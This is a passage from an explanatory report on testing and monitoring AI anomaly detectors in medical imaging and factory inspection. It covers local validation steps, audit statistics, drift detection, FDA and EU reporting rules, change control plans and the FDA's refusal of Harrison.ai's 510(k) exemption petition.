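These standards are voluntary, and researchers don't always follow them. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, reports average compliance of 63% with CLAIM, a similar checklist for AI in medical imaging. A checklist helps a buyer judge the evidence, but a report on a bad detector can still meet every item.

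### Testing the detector before switching it on

In 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, together with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. A practice parameter is professional guidance, not a legal standard of care. In a draft, the ACR recommends that local experts test the software on local data, using measures of acceptable performance that they agreed on beforehand. It also recommends extra oversight for models the FDA doesn't regulate, including foundation models.

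ACR also runs a recognition programme, ARCH-AI. According to ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*, sites declare that they have an AI oversight group, an inventory of their models, a documented process for local testing, and training for users. The programme recognises a site's procedures, so the badge doesn't mean any particular detector passed a test. A formal accreditation scheme is in development, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that ACR's council may approve it in spring 2027.

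ACR sets no sample sizes or pass marks, so each site has to choose its own. A hospital or plant could proceed as follows:

1. Appoint a group that includes a radiologist or qualified inspector and excludes the vendor. Record the software version, the intended use and the pass marks before anyone sees local results.
2. Send the detector images for which the vendor has supplied the correct scores, using the site's own network and file formats. Investigate any difference, since a change as small as JPEG to PNG can ruin the results.
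3. Send it images that it should reject or that may confuse it, such as the wrong body part, a scan with severe metal artefacts or a photograph taken with the lamp off.
4. Test it on stored local cases with a reliable reference standard, including some that staff originally missed.
5. Run a silent trial for long enough to cover nights, weekends and every scanner or production line. Count the flags, failures and delays. Check all disagreements between the detector and the staff, and a random sample of the cases where they agree.
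6. Train users with real examples of the detector's misses and false alarms from the earlier steps.
7. Switch it on for a few users, who record their own opinion before they see the flag. Count how often the flag corrects a mistake and how often it causes one.
8. Decide whether to extend its use, and write down the results that would make the site switch it off.

Steps 2 and 3 may take only a day or two, and they can keep the site from running a long trial with incorrectly connected software. Step 7 is the hardest to fit into a busy department because it adds work to every case. Asking users to form an opinion before they see the alert would defeat the purpose of triage software, so the site can instead show alerts only on randomly chosen days and compare waiting times and missed findings on days with and without alerts.

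A plant that needs formal qualification can use the same steps to prepare, but the qualification body still has to run or supervise its own trials. If the detector fails step 7 because users see its flags too early and miss abnormalities, the site may not need a better model. It can show the flags after the first reading and repeat the step with new cases.

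## Monitoring after release and controlling changes

A detector can get worse even if nobody changes the software. A hospital may replace a CT scanner, or a factory may buy castings from a new foundry, and the new images may no longer resemble those in the validation tests. Engineers call such changes over time drift. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on how AI devices perform in real use, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure as possible causes. The detector itself can also change, if someone edits a phrase or a supplier updates the foundation model.

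### What to log

The software should record the following for every image, including the ones it doesn't flag.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, scanner or camera, and settings | Tracing a change in scores to a piece of equipment |
| Versions of the model, phrases, preprocessing and threshold | Knowing which detector produced the result |
| Anomaly score as well as the flag | Noticing a shift before it changes many flags |
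| Rejected images, failures and delays | Finding images that the detector never scored |
| The user's response to the flag | Counting false alarms and ignored warnings |
| The true outcome, once someone knows it | Measuring sensitivity and specificity |

A detector that has stopped receiving images raises no alarms, which can look the same as a day with no anomalies. Staff should therefore compare the number of scans taken with the number scored.

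The true outcome is the hardest item to get. If a radiologist reads every scan, the report gives a provisional answer within hours, and software can search the reports for abnormalities. But the radiologist may have overlooked the same tumour as the detector, perhaps because they were reassured when it raised no flag. A second radiologist should therefore reread a random sample of scans without seeing the detector's output or the first report. As with the test set, biopsies and follow-up records can supply true outcomes for patients, and cutting parts open can supply them for manufactured parts. A factory can also trace customer returns.

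### Why flagged cases are not enough

Many sites review only the flagged cases, because staff have to look at those anyway. In an invented example, a detector processes 10,000 scans, of which 200 are abnormal. Its specificity stays at 95%, but its sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and abnormal | 190 | 170 |
| Flagged and normal | 490 | 490 |
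| Not flagged but abnormal | 10 | 30 |
| Not flagged and normal | 9,310 | 9,310 |

The number of misses has tripled, but all of them are in scans that nobody reviews. Reviewers of the flagged scans would see only that the share of flags that were correct had fallen from 28% to 26%. If they calculated sensitivity from the scans they reviewed, they would get 100% both times.

A random audit of unflagged cases corrects this:

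estimated misses = misses found × (unflagged cases / unflagged cases audited)

If the hospital audits 934 of the 9,340 scans left unflagged after the fall and finds three abnormal ones, it can estimate that the detector missed 30 in total. Estimated sensitivity is then 170/(170 + 30), or 85%. Because the audit found only three missed scans, the 95% interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 66% to 96%, and a single audit of this size can't establish that sensitivity has fallen.

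The hospital could audit more of the scans that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. Suppose 20 of the 30 misses are among the top-scoring tenth of unflagged scans. Auditing half of that tenth and 5% of the rest would take about the same effort as before but find ten or eleven misses instead of three. The hospital would then have to weight each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a miss from the top tenth counts as two and a miss from the rest counts as 20.

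This gives the team more examples to learn from, but it reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses only from about 16 to about 14, because the few misses from the second group are weighted so heavily. The team still has to audit low-scoring scans, since a zero-shot detector may give an ordinary score to a kind of abnormality it can't recognise.

Software should choose the sample, because people tend to pick interesting cases. The auditors should also receive some flagged scans and some known abnormal ones, unlabelled. Otherwise they will expect every scan to be normal and may read less carefully.

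### How long a fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed

The number of confirmed abnormal cases needed to detect a fall from sensitivity s₀ to s₁ is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.842 × √(s₁(1 − s₁))) / (s₀ − s₁)]²

The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 95% to 85%, the formula gives 43.4, so the team needs 44 confirmed abnormal cases.

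A hospital that does 200 scans a day, 2% of them abnormal, has an average of four abnormal cases a day. If the detector's sensitivity fell by 10 percentage points, it would miss an average of 0.4 more of these cases a day. The hospital would need 11 days to detect the fall if it learned the outcome of every scan, but about 110 days if it learned the outcomes of a random one in ten. Over those 110 days, the detector would miss about 44 more abnormalities than it would have without the fall.

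The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of cases needed when numbers are this small. With 44 cases, investigating after five or more misses gives a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, and waiting for six lowers the chance of detecting the fall to 66%. An exact calculation shows that the team needs 52 cases, which takes 13 days if the hospital knows every outcome. The team investigates if the detector misses six or more of the 52.

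Repeating the test can cause false alarms even if nothing has changed. A hospital that ran the 52-case test every 13 days would have about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The hospital also shouldn't have to wait for a batch to end if the detector suddenly starts missing everything.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates after every confirmed abnormal case. For this example, the team adds ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.10, for each miss and ln(0.85/0.95), or −0.11, for each detection. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. It takes about ten detections to cancel out one miss, so a cluster of misses raises the total quickly. The team investigates when the total crosses a limit, which they can choose by simulation to keep false alarms to, say, one every two years.

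### Drift detectors and direct checks

Drift detectors check for changes in the images or scores and don't need true outcomes. The simplest one counts flags. In the example hospital, the anomaly detector normally flags 6.8% of scans. Using the same error rates as before, the table compares how long it takes to notice two problems by counting flags or by checking outcomes.

| Problem | Counting flags | Checking every outcome | Checking one in ten |
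|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate rises from 5% to 9% | 1.5 days | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| Sensitivity falls from 95% to 85% | 16 months | 11 days | 110 days |

Counting flags works well for the first problem because nearly all scans are normal, but the fall in sensitivity changes the share of flagged scans only from 6.8% to 6.6%. A drop in prevalence from 2% to about 1.8% would have the same effect, so even after 16 months the hospital couldn't tell which had happened.

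Comparing the full distribution of scores is more informative. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of today's scores and a much larger baseline. With 200 new scores, a gap above about 0.096 would occur by chance 5% of the time. If scores followed a bell curve and a new scanner raised each one by half a standard deviation, the gap would be about 0.20, so the test would probably detect the shift within a day.

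This test also has little power to detect new misses. Only 2% of scans are abnormal, so even if all their scores collapsed, the gap would be no larger than 0.02. The test can also flag harmless changes. With 10,000 scores, a gap of 0.014 is statistically significant but may make no practical difference.

ENIQ expects false alarms to rise before misses do, so they are worth tracking. But misses can be high while false alarms are low, as when Cho and colleagues' preset threshold missed most of the defects in MVTec AD 2. Staff should therefore be as concerned about an unusually low number of flags as about an unusually high one.

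Stored images and reference parts help staff find the cause of a change in scores. If staff run the same 200 stored images through a locked detector every night, the scores should match the previous night's. A difference means something in the software has changed, but the test can't reveal a change in the scanner or the patients. A factory can test the camera and lighting too by putting the same good and defective parts on the line each morning. These parts need protection from wear, because a new scratch would change the score.

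The site needs drift detectors, which can quickly alert staff to a new scanner or a failed lamp. It also needs true outcomes, because staff can't measure how many abnormalities the anomaly detector misses without them.

### When to investigate and when to switch off

Staff need to know in advance how to respond to each warning, because a busy department will otherwise delay. The example hospital could use rules like these.

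| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| A stored image gets a different score from a locked detector | Suspend the detector until someone finds the change |
| Some scans have no score | Restore the connection and check those scans in the usual way |
| Fewer than 7 or more than 20 flags a day, two days running | Check the scanners, settings and patient mix, and audit extra unflagged scans |
| Six or more misses among 52 confirmed abnormal cases | Investigate at once, and suspend the detector unless there is a harmless explanation |
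| A miss of a life-threatening abnormality that the detector found reliably in validation | Review the case within a day and look for similar ones |

The limits of 7 and 20 are about two standard deviations from the expected 13.6 flags. If the detector and the case mix stay the same, chance alone will trigger that rule about once a year.

Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he urges hospitals to decide who has the authority to take a device offline. The article suggests using drills to practise three separate decisions: overriding a single output, suspending the device across a unit, and returning it to use. A night-shift radiologist who suspects a fault shouldn't have to wait for a committee before suspending a triage tool.

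Switching the detector off can also cause harm. A hospital that depends on it for triage may have a long queue and no other way to find the urgent scans, and a factory may have dismissed the inspectors it would need. The plan therefore has to include enough people to do the work without the detector.

When a factory discovers a fault in its detector, the parts that the detector has already passed also need attention. Ultrasonic inspectors check their equipment against a reference block, and if a check fails, they commonly re-examine everything they have inspected since the last successful check. The same rule would suit a detector. If a factory makes 20,000 parts a day, a failed check would mean rechecking up to 20,000 parts with daily checks, or up to 140,000 with weekly ones. The factory would also have to hold parts back from customers until the next check passes.

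### Incident reports and registries

US manufacturers have to tell the FDA if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths and serious injuries too. The FDA publishes many of these reports in its MAUDE database.

The American College of Radiology (2026) considers MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse-event reports for medical devices, inadequate for radiology AI. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes the correct finding in the report rather than stopping work to file a complaint. A gradual loss of accuracy can produce only small disagreements like these. MAUDE reports also don't include the number of scans performed, so ten complaints could come from a thousand scans or a million. The American Hospital Association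 has asked the FDA to update adverse-event reporting to capture problems specific to AI, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

ECRI opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Mariah Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), and by November it had begun to receive reports. This gives clinicians another place to report failures, but they can only report the ones they notice.

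The FDA's 2025 request for comment was an early step towards more systematic monitoring. The FDA asked which measures and data sources people use, what triggers a closer investigation, and how they respond when performance falls. It was most interested in methods already in use at scale. The FDA proposed no new rules in the request, and comments closed on December 1, 2025.

In 2026 the FDA gave ECRI a contract to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals (ECRI, 2026). According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so a site that installs a detector now can't rely on the dashboards to find problems with it.

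The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares each site's AI performance with national benchmarks. A registry can show that one hospital's results are unusually poor, or that a product is getting worse everywhere. Pooling data also makes detection faster, because if 100 hospitals like the one in the example each confirmed a tenth of their outcomes, they would collect 40 confirmed abnormal cases a day and could detect a shared fall in sensitivity in about a day.

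However, a fall from 95% to 85% at one of those hospitals would lower the pooled figure by only 0.1 percentage points. The registry therefore has to report each site separately, and a small site will still need months to collect enough cases. Registries also need comparable outputs. Products that flag "abnormal" are much harder to compare than products that flag bleeding, because "abnormal" may cover different findings in each product.

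Monitoring also costs money, and the American College of Radiology points out that US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large hospitals may be able to absorb the cost, but small practices often have to trust the manufacturer.

EU law gives manufacturers more explicit duties. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires them to collect and analyse data on each device throughout its life. They must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone dies or there is a serious threat to public health. Indirect harm counts, so a missed diagnosis can qualify as a serious incident.

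The MDR also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. These reports could reveal a gradual loss of accuracy if hospitals send the manufacturer their data. The European Commission's proposed revision of the MDR would change some reporting rules, so manufacturers should check the current text. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to medical devices, hospitals will also have to monitor the high-risk systems they use and retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

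### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer usually needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This can delay useful repairs. A predetermined change control plan avoids the delay by letting the FDA review specified future changes along with the original device.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effect on benefits and risks. The final guidance covers devices that reach the market through 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval (the route for the highest-risk devices). The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated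 Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

For example, the maker of a zero-shot detector cleared for bleeding on head CT might plan to reset the threshold for new scanners. The plan would specify how many normal scans the maker collects from each scanner, how it sets the threshold, and what sensitivity and specificity the detector must reach on fresh cases. If the detector missed those targets, the maker couldn't release the change under the plan. Adding skull fractures to the list of findings would be a new claim and would generally need a new submission.

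In comments to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) supports these plans but calls their use voluntary and inconsistent. RSNA (2026) argues that keeping a model locked can itself increase risk when patients and imaging methods change. It wants the FDA to make the plans mandatory, and manufacturers to publish version histories and keep old versions available. A hospital could then run the old and new versions on the same scans to find out whether an update caused a new problem.

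### When a supplier updates the foundation model

CLIP's weights are public, so a manufacturer can store a copy and use the same file for years. A detector that sends images to a model on another company's server is harder to control. The supplier may update the model to make it better at conversation or reduce its running costs, without knowing that a hospital uses it to look for tumours.

An update can improve the AUROC and still make the old threshold wrong, for example by lowering every score. The manufacturer therefore has to compare individual scores and flags as well as the AUROC. If none of 299 representative images gains or loses a flag, the manufacturer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar images would.

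In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced model update, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Nightly tests are worth running, but they detect a change only after it has happened. By then, the new model could have processed scans from up to 200 patients in the example hospital. If the model's answers normally vary a little, the manufacturer must first measure that variation by running the same images many times. The nightly images should be separate from the final test set because the supplier could store them and train on them.

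A contract gives better protection. It should let the manufacturer stay on a named version, require the supplier to give notice of any change, and allow the manufacturer enough time to repeat its tests before the supplier retires the old version. If the supplier won't agree to this, the model isn't suitable for a device whose missed anomalies could kill someone.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked how manufacturers can detect and respond to suppliers' updates, and mentioned contracts and technical controls as possible answers, according to Covington. The law firm Katten (2026) says monitoring may have to cover the supplier's model as well as the manufacturer's own.

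The FDA also suggested a voluntary file in which a supplier could confidentially describe its model to the agency and commit to notifying manufacturers of updates. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so each manufacturer would still have to show that its finished device is safe and effective. The FDA asks what would make the file useful when suppliers have little incentive to disclose anything.

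### Edited phrases and other local changes

A detector's phrases are easier to edit than its model, and the person editing them may not think of the edit as a software change. An inspector who notices that the detector misses corrosion might add "corroded" to the abnormal phrases. The detector averages those phrases into one vector, so the new word also changes the scores of parts with cracks, dents or no fault.

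The site should therefore restrict who can edit phrases, give every list a version number, and keep the old list ready to restore. The tests to repeat depend on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat before routine use |
|---|---|
| New scanner, lamp or camera | Transfer to the new images, followed by the threshold |
| New threshold | Sensitivity and false-positive rate on fresh cases, including subgroups |
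| Edited phrase or preprocessing | All accuracy tests, including subgroups and the threshold |
| New foundation model or chip | All accuracy tests, followed by a silent trial |
| New way of displaying flags | Tests with users |
| New finding, organ or part | The full validation, starting with the intended use |

The test cases need regular replacement because reusing the same cases to choose between phrase lists inflates the results, as it does before release. Audits of unflagged cases regularly supply new test cases, including anomalies the detector missed.

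In safety-critical inspection, a change can also require re-qualification. For ordinary ultrasound, a short physical argument may be enough, such as showing that a replacement probe produces the same beam. No such argument exists for a new foundation model, so the qualification body will probably want new blind trials. A plant therefore has good reason to keep an older model that works.

### Could monitoring replace premarket review?

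On October 22, 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some products from 510(k) review. The petition covered the four types of radiology software for triage, detection and diagnosis. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with clearance for a related product could release new ones without another 510(k), according to the Federal Register notice (2025). In return, it would have to monitor performance after release, disclose more information and train users. The existing special controls would still apply.

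Harrison.ai argues that slow review also harms patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company writes that doctors elsewhere can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, while US patients wait for readings that may come too late. It cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. These concerns are serious, but a shortage of radiologists doesn't show that a particular product is accurate enough to help.

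The FDA had to respond within 180 days, because the law otherwise treats such a petition as granted. According to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed.

The American College of Radiology set out ten conditions in case the FDA granted a modified exemption. Manufacturers would have to take part in an independent national registry and sell exempted devices only to sites that also took part. They would also need previous clearance for the same type of device and a similar kind of image and clinical use. Clearance of a task-specific model would not let a company release a general-purpose foundation model without review, unless the new device did a similar specific task. That condition would have excluded most zero-shot detectors meant to find anything abnormal from the exemption.

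RSNA opposed the exemption outright. It argued that radiology AI can fail silently, through a missed finding or a wrongly delayed scan, and that monitoring systems are not developed enough to catch such failures. It also wanted hospitals to be able to report problems directly to the FDA, because a vendor can't observe how its product interacts with other companies' software.

The FDA refused the petition in a letter dated April 1, 2026. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption and that doing so would not be in the public interest. One reason was that a manufacturer's experience with one product doesn't guarantee good work on the next, since a new finding may require different data, clinical experts and reference standards.

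The FDA also rejected the claim that users would readily notice a change in performance. When it considers an exemption, it asks whether users can detect such changes before they cause harm or whether the changes would add little risk. But a radiologist often doesn't know whether the software's answer is correct when it appears. Confirming a flag on a screening mammogram, for example, may take a biopsy. Even an organised monitoring programme can take months to detect a substantial fall in sensitivity at one hospital, which supports the FDA's position.

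Over several years, according to the letter, the FDA put every 510(k) application for one type of device on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the test methods or results. Many of the manufacturers already had clearance for a similar product. The FDA takes this as evidence that review is still necessary, while Harrison.ai takes it as a sign that the FDA's demands need "a closer look". The hold rate alone can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't separate unsafe devices from incomplete paperwork. But it does show that previous clearance doesn't reliably predict whether a company's next application will be complete.

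The FDA suggested that manufacturers use change control plans for some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that the plans don't solve its main problem, the evidence needed for products with many findings. It wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies. The American College of Radiology proposed something similar for devices restricted to users who can interpret the images independently. But even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so users' expertise is a weak reason to skip reader studies.

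In its August discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before release if manufacturers monitored them closely afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for drift. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to such manufacturers, supports this trade because a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients. Lenz (2026), a regulatory expert at a law firm, is more cautious. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz writes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring rules may require new legal powers.

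Monitoring can provide evidence that no premarket study could. If a condition appears in one scan in 10,000, a hospital that does 200 scans a day would need six years to collect 44 cases. A registry of 100 such hospitals could collect them in 22 days if it recorded every outcome. For a zero-shot detector meant to catch rare abnormalities, pooled monitoring may be the only practical way to measure sensitivity to many of them.

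But the misses can harm patients while the data accumulate. This risk may be acceptable for triage software if a radiologist still reads every scan carefully and the hospital measures whether unflagged patients wait longer. It would be much harder to justify for software that signs off scans without a radiologist, where only an audit could reveal the misses.

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, with a wide range of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Nick Paul Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Until the rules change, manufacturers of radiology AI have to provide their evidence before release, and hospitals that want to know whether a detector keeps working have to arrange much of the monitoring themselves.
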